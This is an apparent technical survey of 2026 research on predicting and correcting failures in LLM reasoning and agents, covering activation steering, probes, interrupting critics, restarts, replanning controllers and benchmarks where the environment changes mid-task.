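*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that steering reflection can improve accuracy indirectly, but the vector represents reflection rather than correctness. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for a vector more closely tied to noticing mistakes. They inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning and let it continue. On GSM8K problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the correct final answer in 55–78% of cases even though their reasoning still ended with a wrong result.

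The researchers then compared the activations during these final answers with those during answers that followed correct reasoning. They call the difference between the two averages the critique vector. Because both groups of answers were correct, this difference should reflect the recovery from the error. It could also reflect the presence of corrupted reasoning in the model's input, but they found that activations still differed between cases where the model recovered and cases where it did not.

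Adding the vector helped models find mistakes in written solutions, and they located about 5 percentage points more errors on a set of competition maths problems. It also helped them recover from the inserted errors. Qwen3-4B solved 77% of the altered GSM8K problems without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added, and slightly over 50% with it subtracted. This is good evidence that a fixed vector can improve error correction in at least some conditions.

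The gains on ordinary problems were much smaller. Across four models and four benchmarks, adding the vector changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +6.6 points, and nine of the 16 results were zero or negative. The largest gain was two more correct answers on a test with 30 problems. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on unaltered GSM8K problems rose from 57.7% to 62.9%, but this gain is hard to interpret because the same model solved 96% of them in an earlier experiment in the paper.

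An inserted error may also be easier for a model to correct than its own mistake. When R1-8B's own reasoning on GSM8K reached a wrong result, its final answer was usually wrong too. The model failed to recover from a wrong result on 15.6% of problems and recovered on 1.9%. Phan and colleagues add that their vector acts at every token, so it can make a model revise work that was already correct. With steering, Qwen3-4B became somewhat worse at recognising correct solutions.

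Steering need not disrupt the corrections that a model already makes. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) tested a different vector, meant to stabilise the final answer, on 100 maths problems that a model had solved by checking and revising its work. With steering, the model still solved 97 of them. Because it had already solved all 100, the test could show whether steering introduced errors but not whether it corrected any.

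### A readable failure that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether steering can fix a failure that a probe can detect. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 multiple-choice medical questions ten times. When at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled any wrong response longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". Over 99% of wrong responses were that long, so the label essentially means a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right. These should be the easiest failures to correct, because the model can already produce the right answer.

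A linear probe on the last token of a finished response separated overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common category. It detected only 34% of the overthinking cases. The signal was weak but unlikely to be due to chance. A probe could also separate overthinking responses from correct responses to the same set of questions, with up to 81.5% accuracy. Before the model started its response, a probe could barely identify overthinking (54.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%), so the pattern seems to develop as the model writes.

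Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model on 1,273 test questions. They fall into five families:

- adding the difference between the average activations of correct and failed responses
- adding a probe's weights instead
- steering at several layers at once
- using vectors from the end of the prompt, before the response
- combining several directions into a subspace, in case a single one was too restrictive.

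None of the 29 raised accuracy significantly, and seven lowered it significantly by the usual 5% standard. The largest increase was 1.8 points. In the runs that Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38–56% of answers, but the corrections did not outnumber the new mistakes. The table compares some of the 29 with other methods. The counts in its first two rows follow from the percentages that Liu reports.

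| Method | Change in accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector chosen for the type of failure | −0.2 points | about 142 | about 144 |
| Direction shared by all failure types | −12.1 points | about 125 | about 279 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 points | 131 | 177 |
| Learned non-linear edit | +2.8 points | 140 | 104 |
| Prompt asking the model to criticise its answer | −5.9 points | 133 | 208 |

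For the vector chosen by failure type, the 95% interval ran from −2.8 to +2.4 points, so a small benefit is still possible. Liu argues that the 29 results together make a benefit of 2.5 points extremely unlikely. But the tests used the same questions and many closely related vectors, so they were not independent, which weakens the argument.

Erasure removes a direction from the activation instead of adding one. If d is a direction of length 1, erasure replaces the activation h with h − (h·d)d. For example, erasing (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas it should have helped or done nothing if the direction contained only the failure. In a smaller test on 300 questions, erasing ten random directions raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points, so the drop was specific to the overthinking direction.

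The learned edit was a small neural network that took the activation at layer 16 and calculated what to add to it. Unlike a fixed vector, it could change each activation differently. Liu trained it to move overthinking activations toward the average for correct responses while leaving correct ones mostly unchanged. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%, with a p-value of 0.025. Liu treats this as a separate hypothesis from the 29 failures. If it counted as the thirtieth attempt, the result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, so the gain needs replication.

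Liu also tested triggered steering on 300 questions, using a probe at each token to determine whether to add the vector. Constant steering lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 52.0%. The four triggered versions avoided much of that loss, scoring between 57.0% and 62.7%, but none differed significantly from no steering. The best one changed 45 answers from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong.

The probe was part of the problem. Liu had trained it on the last token of finished responses, and in the middle of a response it rated the model as more likely wrong than right at 93% of tokens. A stricter threshold still triggered steering at 61% of tokens. A probe trained on activations from the middle of a response might work better.

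The signal was more useful for abstention. A related probe, trained to predict whether an answer was correct, had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. When the system answered only the 60% of questions with the best scores, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Taking a majority vote over ten responses on all the questions gave 72.7% accuracy, but the model had to generate ten times as many responses.

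### Why a readable failure may resist steering

Liu suggests that the overthinking direction is entangled with the computation the model uses to answer questions. A probe can still detect the failure from a mixture of signals, but adding the vector also changes all the other signals in the mixture.

To measure this overlap, Liu averaged the vectors for three types of failure and calculated how much of each one was at right angles to the average:

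specificity = (squared length of the part at right angles) / (squared length of the whole vector)

Overthinking had a specificity of 0.119, meaning that about 88% of its vector's squared length lay along the shared direction. In two dimensions, the vector (0.94, 0.34) has about the same specificity if the shared direction is (1, 0). Steering along the shared direction caused the 12.1-point drop.

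For comparison, Liu built a vector for refusing harmful requests, which had a specificity of 0.999. Steering with it increased refusals on 50 borderline requests from four to as many as nine, which also confirmed that the steering code worked. However, the shared average was taken over three vectors that included overthinking but not refusal, which partly guaranteed that refusal would have the higher specificity. With refusal included in the average, specificity was 0.335 for overthinking and 0.851 for refusal. The gap is still large, but two examples are too few to establish that specificity predicts whether steering will work.

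Liu acknowledges that erasure may instead cause damage because the overthinking direction is itself a necessary part of correct reasoning, in which case there is no separate failure signal to isolate. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Liu took the vectors from the end of the prompt or the end of the response, which may also have been the wrong place. Ward and colleagues got their best backtracking vectors from shortly before the backtracking began. A vector from the point where the reasoning goes wrong might work better, although Subhnil and colleagues' results suggest that this point is hard to find.

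Liu obtained similar null results with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and targeted steering also failed to help on 300 science and maths questions. The finding therefore applies to more than one model and subject, but only to fixed linear steering of fairly small models. It is compatible with Phan and colleagues' success because their models had to recover from a simple slip in problems they could usually solve, and a general push toward criticism was often enough. A medical question has several plausible answers, so the same kind of push can just as easily move the model away from the right one.

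### Steering an agent toward success

None of these experiments involved an agent that acts on an environment. Kaur and colleagues provide a preliminary test with their Llama-2 agent in ScienceWorld. They used their step labels from conformal prediction to build a vector from the difference between successful and failing activations. They added the vector once per run, at a strength of 0.025, and chose the third step because successful and failing runs began to diverge there.

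Steering raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. If this figure covers all 525 test tasks, that is about six more successes, which could easily be due to chance. Methods that use more compute did considerably better on the same tests. Generating several attempts and keeping the best gained 2.8 points, and two forms of additional training gained 4.2 and 6.8. Kaur and colleagues nonetheless call the steering gain competitive with these methods. They also trained probes on ALFWorld but give no steering result for it.

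In one example, the unsteered agent acted as if it were already holding a thermometer when it wasn't, and repeated the same actions, while the steered agent followed the instructions in order and finished the task. Such examples illustrate how steering might help an agent, but they don't establish how often it helps.

Every run received the same steering at step 3, whether or not the agent was in difficulty. The steering was not continuous, and no error score triggered it. The export agent would be steered even on nights when the old command still worked, and if the empty list arrived at step 7, the steering would already have ended.

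## Interrupting a run to warn the agent, undo a step or replan

A program can interrupt an agent's run instead of changing its activations. It can put a warning into the context, undo the last action so that the agent tries again, or make the agent revise its remaining steps. Any of these might rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured both effects and found that interruptions based on an apparently accurate failure predictor can make an agent perform much worse.

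### Counting recoveries and disruptions

They ran agents on the same tasks with and without interruptions. A task counts as a recovery if the agent fails without interruptions and succeeds with them, and as a disruption if the opposite happens. Let p be the failure rate without interruptions, r the share of those failures that become successes, and d the share of successes that become failures. Then

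change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

In one test, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters answered 58 of 100 questions correctly without interruptions. Interrupting it recovered 7 of the 42 failures but lost 11 of the 58 successes, so its success rate fell by 4 points. Here r is 7/42, or 16.7%, and d is 11/58, or 19.0%, which puts the threshold at about 53%. Interruptions lowered the success rate because the model's failure rate, 42%, was below that threshold.

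The same model failed far more often on ALFWorld's household tasks. In a pilot with 50 tasks, p was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. Because p was above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82%, the formula predicted a gain. With these rounded figures, the gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points.

In this pilot, d is nearly five times r, yet there are more recoveries than disruptions because failures far outnumber successes. Out of 100 tasks, 12% of the 89 failures is about 11 recoveries, and 56% of the 11 successes is about 6 disruptions. Vasudev and colleagues confuse the ratio of the rates with the ratio of the counts. They write that d/r was below 1 wherever interruptions helped on ALFWorld, which is true of the counts but not of the rates. They also advise developers to avoid interruptions when d/r is above 1. Applied to the rates, that advice would have ruled out the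 pilot's gain. Comparing p with the threshold is safer.

A pilot of this size gives only a rough estimate of d, because one pass over the 50 tasks contains about five successes. The pilot correctly predicted a gain but overestimated its size. Given the model's 94% failure rate over all 202 ALFWorld tasks, the pilot's values of r and d would give a gain of about 8 points, but the actual gains were between 1.1 and 2.8 points.

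### Results with a critic that reads text

The failure predictor was a critic, a separate 0.6-billion-parameter language model that reads the text of a run rather than the agent's activations. The researchers trained it on 7,636 steps from two benchmarks: HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA, whose tasks require web browsing and other tools. They labelled each step with the final outcome of its run. On tasks left out of training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94.

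When the critic put the probability of failure above 0.6, the system responded in one of two ways. A rollback undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. A warning let the action stand but told the agent that it might lead to failure. Each run had a limit of 15 actions and three interruptions. The researchers tested both responses with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, which makes four versions:

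| Benchmark | Agent | Success without interruptions | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
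| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and even the best version lowered MiniMax's HotPotQA score by about 26 points. The clearest gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, or 17 more successes in 606 runs (p = 0.014). If this p-value is not already corrected for the four versions tested, a standard correction would raise it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate of its size.

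These success rates are more reliable than the paper's totals for recoveries and disruptions. MiniMax's share of the totals for HotPotQA and GAIA is 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would have left its success rate almost unchanged.

The critic's AUROC is pooled, so it may overstate how well the critic could tell which runs to interrupt. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen's success rate was 51.0% with the critic and 49.0% when the system interrupted equally often but at random steps. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that interruptions themselves cause most of the harm, whatever triggers them. But the results would also be similar if the critic's scores contained little information about individual runs.

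Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Of six values from 0.4 to 0.9 tested for Qwen on HotPotQA, the best still left its success rate 3 points below normal. More detailed warnings, written by the agent's own model, raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. Neither kind of warning added facts from outside the run.

### Interrupting agents that already had the answer

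On HotPotQA, the agent would have completed every run that the interruptions spoiled correctly at step 0 or 1 without them. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer at once, but the critic interrupted it and it started searching. The search set off another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without giving an answer. For MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

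Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend allowing no interruptions before step 2, which they estimate would recover 2 to 3 points. Waiting longer did not make interruptions useful on HotPotQA. When the system could interrupt only after step 5, Qwen's success rate was 53.0%, compared with 57.0% without interruptions.

Waiting also removed the benefit on ALFWorld. When it was interrupted only late in a run, Qwen succeeded on 4.3% of tasks with rollbacks and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 5.8% with no interruptions. The gain on ALFWorld seems to have come from early interruptions, so a delay that protects good runs on one kind of task may not suit another.

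### How much a perfect critic could gain

A perfect critic would interrupt only runs that were going to fail. The disruption rate d would then be zero, and the gain would be the failure rate p times the recovery rate r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this gain for rollbacks on HotPotQA by counting recoveries and ignoring disruptions. It was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Qwen failed 43% of the time, so its gain implies a recovery rate of only about 18%. Because these estimates already assume perfect prediction, only a more effective response could raise them.

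Making two complete attempts and always keeping the better one would gain more, with increases of 11.0 points for Qwen, 6.7 for GLM and 11.0 for MiniMax. This also requires picking the better attempt every time. When one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed, the critic picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

Judging by the same figures, chance seems to account for many of the recoveries and disruptions. If each of two ordinary attempts by Qwen succeeds 57% of the time and at least one succeeds on 68% of tasks, then 11% of tasks fail the first time and succeed the second, and another 11% do the opposite. By the definitions above, a plain repeat has a recovery rate of 11/43, or 26%, and a disruption rate of 11/57, or 19%. Rollbacks recovered only 18% of Qwen's failures, so starting again might have recovered more.

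MiniMax's losses are too large to explain this way. The gap between its perfect-critic result and its actual result implies that rollbacks spoiled about 46% of its good runs. The same calculation gives 17% for a plain repeat.

### False alarms over many steps

The values of r and d depend both on how often the system interrupts a run and on what happens when it does. A developer who is choosing a threshold needs to separate the two. Vasudev and colleagues do not take this step, but their formula extends easily:

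gain = p × (detection rate) × (recovery if alarmed) − (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate) × (disruption if alarmed)

The detection rate is the share of failing runs that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that do. The formula assumes that the system leaves runs without an alarm unchanged.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and 300 would fail. The trigger detects 240 of those (80%), and the response rescues 48 of the 240 (20%). The trigger also interrupts 70 of the 700 runs that would have succeeded (10%), and the interruption makes 35 of them fail (50%). The net gain is 13 successful runs, or 1.3 percentage points.

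Now suppose that, instead of the 10% rate, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 15 steps. If the steps are independent, a good run has about a 54% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^15). If the other figures stay the same, the system still rescues 48 runs but spoils about 188, a net loss of 14 points. Even if the repeated checks detected every failing run, the loss would be nearly 13 points. The system would need a false-alarm rate below about 1% per step to break even in the original example.

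In practice, the total could be well below 54%, because several false alarms may fall on the same good run. But it can also be high even when the critic's AUROC is excellent. The critic's AUROC on Qwen's runs was 0.98, yet in the test where Qwen answered 58 of 100 questions correctly by itself, the system interrupted it at least three times on 78 questions. Only 42 of the 100 runs would have failed without interruption, so at least 36 of the 58 good runs were interrupted at least three times.

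The weak early signals that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found within tasks would make the trade-off worse. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.55 and its scores for failing and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, it detects only about 13% of failing runs at a false-alarm rate of 10%. With the other figures from the example, interrupting runs would lose 2.7 points. Stopping a run, as in Ruan and colleagues' abort cascade, is the extreme case. It never rescues a failing run, and a false alarm always ends a run that would have succeeded, so the only possible benefit is saved computation.

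### Correcting a robot by type of failure

A robot controller provides a closer example of acting on activations. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a probe for models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The probe is a small recurrent network rather than a linear probe. Before each short sequence of movements, it reads activations from one of the model's layers and combines them with information from earlier in the run. It predicts whether the robot will fail and which of ten types of failure is likely.

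When the score passes a threshold, the system pauses the robot and responds to the predicted type of failure. In simulation, it has three options:

- If the robot is about to put an object in the wrong place, the system moves the gripper a short distance towards the right one.
- If the robot is about to miss its grip, the system moves the gripper sideways.
- For any other predicted failure, the model plans again from the current position.

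The model then resumes control. In one example, the robot would have put a mug on the table instead of on a shelf, but it succeeded after the correction.

Podolinsky and colleagues report no success rates or trial counts for these corrections. Their abstract describes steering as improving task success, but they show only a few example runs in simulation and on a real robot, and they acknowledge that they did not evaluate the corrections. Without runs in which a false alarm triggers a correction, nobody can calculate r and d.

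The probe was trained only on the part of each failed run before the failure became apparent, and its threshold was calibrated to limit false alarms and missed failures together. In 7 of 14 repeats of a simulated experiment, the calibration data supported a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and early detection of at least 35% of failures. In the other seven, the method set no threshold. Where it did set one, the probe detected 58.1% of failures in time on familiar tasks, with false alarms in 10.4% of good runs. On new tasks, it detected 37.0% of failures in time, with false alarms in 15.5% of good runs.

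The robot failed in 58% of all runs in this simulator. If that rate also applies to the new tasks, the extended formula gives

gain = 0.58 × 0.37 × (recovery if alarmed) − 0.42 × 0.155 × (disruption if alarmed)

Corrections would therefore help as long as the disruption rate after false alarms was less than about 3.3 times the recovery rate after correct alarms. They could be quite imperfect and still help, mainly because the robot fails so often. But the probe's figures pool different tasks, and recovery may be rarer on the hardest ones, where many of the alarms could occur.

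Choosing the right correction is harder. On new simulated tasks, the probe classified the type of failure correctly 20–26% of the time, averaged across types, compared with 14% for guessing. A misclassified failure can still get the right correction, since seven of the ten types lead to the same response, but a robot about to miss its grip could easily get a correction meant for a different failure.

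### Restarting after a run has finished

A system can avoid disturbing a run by waiting until it ends and then deciding whether to start again. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared this with interrupting the agent partway in *Last Step Matters*. Five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters researched difficult questions on the web, attempting each question eight times. At each step, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The experiments used this score and the probabilities of the generated tokens, but no activations.

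Confidence at the end of a run predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals exceeded 0.60 on average, and at 90% of the way through they were all still below 0.70. The main prompt asked how useful the next search would be, not whether the final answer would be right. But asking about the final answer, in two other ways, showed the same pattern on one model.

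Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, 86.8% of runs contained an explicit change such as "let me try a different approach", and runs averaged 8.5 such changes. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon is a poor guide to its final answer.

One model's questions were split into three levels of difficulty to check whether difficulty alone explained this result. At each level, confidence had an AUROC of 0.49–0.57 just before the last change of direction and 0.74–0.82 five steps after it. A live system could not use this directly, because a change of direction can be identified as the last only after the run ends.

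Checking confidence halfway through a run causes far more false alarms than checking at the end. If the system flags runs with confidence below 80 at the halfway point, it detects 62% of failures, and 68% of the flagged runs are failures. Since 62% of all runs failed, it also flags nearly half of the successful runs. With a threshold of 90 at the end of the run, it detects 76% of failures and flags about 17% of the successful runs. These false-alarm rates are approximate because they come from averages over several models and benchmarks.

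Li and colleagues then compared two existing methods on two models and three benchmarks. One interrupts the agent when its confidence falls below 80 and makes it reflect and replan. The other lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 90, restarts the task with a message that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar total number of steps, restarting was more accurate on every benchmark with both models.

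This is good evidence for restarting on such tasks, but it does not isolate the effect of timing, because the two methods also differ in their thresholds and in what the agent does next. Restarting can also be disruptive when the first answer was right but the agent had low confidence in it, because the new attempt starts from the claim that this answer is probably wrong.

Web searches also change nothing, so an agent can repeat them safely, but an agent that has deleted files or sent payments cannot start again from the same point. Mid-run confidence may be more useful in those cases. On TerminalBench 2.0, where agents' command-line actions have lasting effects, stated confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Agents also changed direction less often, in 50.0% of runs.

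Another option is to look for specific signs of trouble in the agent's behaviour, such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Li and colleagues had a second model do this by reading one agent's BrowseComp runs. Halfway through the runs, the second model's judgements had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the second model.

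### Replanning around a missing step

The controller in *Verify–Backtrack Loop* uses fixed rules instead of a failure score to decide when to intervene. It keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal at the top. The agent's own model checks the current goal when the goal is new, after an action fails, and after an important change in the environment. Any missing step the check finds goes on top of the stack.

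After two failures in a row on the same goal, the model diagnoses the cause. The controller then adds a missing step, tries again if the error was temporary, or returns to the previous goal if the plan was wrong or the current path cannot work. In one example, an agent had to settle a dinner bill through a payment app, but its first request failed because it was not logged in. The controller added logging in as a new goal, and the agent completed the task. The standard agent kept making unauthorised requests and malformed login attempts until it ran out of steps.

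The table compares success rates for a standard agent and the same agent with the controller:

| Model | AppWorld, normal tasks | AppWorld, harder tasks | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.3% → 35.7% | 8.6% → 30.7% | 81.3% → 87.3% | 33.2% → 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% → 50.0% | 30.2% → 31.7% | 85.1% → 94.8% | 50.7% → 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.1% → 66.1% | 56.1% → 60.0% | 84.3% → 94.8% | 57.8% → 71.6% |

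Success rates rose in every case, including on tasks where the standard agent already succeeded more than 80% of the time, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4o completed only two more of the 168 normal AppWorld tasks, while Qwen completed about 92 more of the 417 harder ones.

The paper does not count recoveries and disruptions separately, but the formula gives a lower limit on the recovery rate. GPT-4o failed 14.9% of ALFWorld tasks without the controller and gained 9.7 points with it. The controller therefore recovered at least 65% of the failures, and more if it disrupted any runs that would have succeeded. That is far above the 12% in the ALFWorld pilot by Vasudev and colleagues, though the results are not directly comparable because the experiments used different models and the pilot allowed 15 actions instead of 50. Telling the agent which step is missing, rather than warning it that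 it may fail, gives it something to act on, which could explain part of the difference.

Replanning can still make an agent less successful than the standard agent when part of the system is missing. Without the diagnosis after repeated failures, GPT-4o's success rate on normal AppWorld tasks was 39.3%, compared with 48.8% for the standard agent. Without the checks on each goal, Qwen's success rate on ALFWorld was 76.1%, compared with 81.3% for the standard agent.

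The controller also uses more computation. On the harder AppWorld tasks, Qwen used about twice as many tokens per run, but 44% fewer per completed task because it succeeded much more often. On ScienceWorld, tokens per completed task rose by 71%.

The controller revises the plan without undoing the agent's earlier actions, so a payment to the wrong person would not be reversed. Its rules may also miss the export agent's problem, since an empty list is neither an error nor an obvious change in the environment. A probe could trigger a check at that point if the activations contained a sign of trouble.

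## Whether a trigger helps when the environment changes

The export agent fails because somebody renamed a command and the old name still runs, so the agent gets no error message. Most experiments on triggers used environments that stayed the same, so they cannot show whether a trigger would help with a change like this. Several groups have now built benchmarks in which the environment changes, and their results show how much performance agents lose and at what point they go wrong.

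### How much a change costs

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built pairs of command-line tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same instructions and automatic grader, but in one, something a successful agent relied on is no longer true. For example, a folder that used to accept new files may now be read-only. The agent is not told about the change.

Their method, AGNI, creates each pair in three steps:

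1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task several times, and an analysis of these runs lists the assumptions behind the successful ones.
2. GPT-5.5 rewrites the environment to make one of those assumptions false.
3. The changed task stays in the benchmark only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 can solve it in at least one new attempt.

Seven models attempted 345 pairs from three sources, with five runs per task. On Endless Terminals, average success was 84.1% without the change and 53.4% with it. Average success fell by 26.0 points to 37.6% on TB-Lite, and by 16.5 points to 39.8% on Terminal-Bench 2. The table shows the 140 Endless Terminals pairs. A "retry" means the agent repeated an approach that had just failed, or tried a superficial variation of it.

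| Model | Success, original task | Success, changed task | Changed-task runs with a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% |

Success on the original tasks does not reliably predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the change and 12.8 points worse after it. These figures cover only changes that break the reference solution, because AGNI discards the rest, and they do not measure how often such changes occur in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 may have an advantage, because every changed task is one that it had solved at least once.

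The environment can also change during a run. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 227 tasks in which a program alters the environment or the available tools when certain conditions hold. For example, prices might change while an agent is buying the cheapest flight. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the tasks. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent passes those only if it recognises this and tells the user, which is a form of abstention. The 35.39% reflects the tasks' ordinary difficulty as well as the effect of the changes, so it is not comparable with the drops in AGNI.

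*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more clearly. Its agents have 28 tools and work through five tasks in a row. With ordinary tool names, 15 models completed all five tasks in 93% of episodes on average. With random names such as fn_x9, which force the agent to find out what each tool does, the figure was 32%. It fell to 23% when seven of the 28 names also moved to different tools between tasks, so the unfamiliar names caused most of the drop. When random timeouts and tight step limits were added as well, only 3% of episodes succeeded.

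*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when a hidden rule changes. The agent has to choose the best of four actions for each case, such as how strongly to intervene, and it can test cases of its own to work out which factors matter. Partway through, without notice, a new factor replaces one of the old ones and another factor's effect reverses. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, the best of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.25. The six models that had clearly learned something before the change lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after it, and at the end of the episode they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

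### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

To recover, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out what has changed, and revise its plan. The export agent would have to treat the empty list as suspicious, discover that the command has a new name, and then call export_archive. An error score can directly help only with the first step. The agent may still fail to use the new name even after discovering it.

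Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label how far each run on the changed Endless Terminals tasks got. A run counted as recognising the change if the agent explicitly treated the evidence as unexpected, and as revising if the agent got past the obstacle with a new approach.

| Model | Recognised the change | Diagnosed it | Revised successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
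| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

Grok and GPT-5.5 noticed the change equally often, but Grok then lost far more runs. Singh and colleagues conclude that recognition alone does not explain the difference between strong and weak agents. Grok ran without extended reasoning and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, which may account for some of the gap.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of what an alarm could achieve, assuming that only runs that recognised the change went on to revise successfully. Grok recognised the change in 80.0% of runs and revised successfully in 47.1%, so 59% of the runs that recognised it went on to revise successfully. If a perfect alarm made every run notice the change, and the newly alerted runs revised successfully at the same rate, successful revisions would rise from 47% to 59% of all runs. Without an alarm, they would rise to 77% if Grok followed through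 as often as GPT-5.5 does after recognising the change.

For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives the opposite result. The model revised successfully in about 96% of the runs where it recognised the change, so better diagnosis could add only about three points, while noticing every change could add about 19. Alarms may therefore be more useful for strong agents, which usually respond correctly once they notice a problem.

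However, some of these runs had no sign of a problem for a probe to detect. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to build a login service. The changed environment contained a setting that pointed the service's database to a missing file, so the program built normally but crashed when it started. In one run, the agent launched the program, saw the error and fixed it. In another, the agent checked only that the program file existed before declaring the task complete. The error had not yet occurred in that run, so the activations could not contain it. A trigger would have helped only if it had made the agent launch the program for some other reason.

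Singh and colleagues also tested instructions that described the change but not how to deal with it. These recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. The rest of the loss remained even though the agents knew exactly what was different. An alarm would probably recover less than these instructions did, because it does not identify the change and it arrives after the agent has started on the wrong plan.

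Diagnosis seems to matter even for agents that find a way around the obstacle. Grok completed the task in 64% of the runs where it revised its approach after a diagnosis, but in only 20% of those where it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. This is a correlation, and easier tasks may also be easier to diagnose.

The failures in the other benchmarks also occur at more than one stage. Hui and colleagues found that agents repeatedly kept acting on outdated information, misdiagnosed what triggered the change, and didn't check the result after adapting. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent's final description of the rule was identical to the one it gave before the rule changed in 36.3% of eligible episodes. In 17.7% of episodes, agents identified that a factor had been replaced but missed that its effect had reversed. The opposite happened in 4.1%, so an agent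 can notice that the rule has changed and still describe the new one incorrectly.

### What happens without a diagnosis

An agent that knows its tools have changed can often recover by trying them one after another, but this takes many steps. Toh and colleagues describe a shorter method for their benchmark, which they call cycle tracing. Suppose an agent has learned that tool A reads files, B lists folders and C searches. The names then move, so that A searches, B reads and C lists. The agent wants to read a file:

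- It calls A and gets a search. Searching used to be under C, so it tries C next.
- It calls C and gets a folder listing. Listing used to be under B, so it tries B next.
- It calls B and reads the file.

This takes two more calls than if the names had stayed the same. In the benchmark, each change moves seven names in one such cycle, so tracing takes at most six extra calls for an agent that knows all the old names. The expected number is 4.25 per task, including tasks that need none of the moved tools.

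At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 23.7 extra actions per task and Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9. After discovering that a name had moved, Gemini called the next tool in the cycle within three actions 11.0% of the time, close to the 10.8% expected by chance. Sonnet did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% expected by chance.

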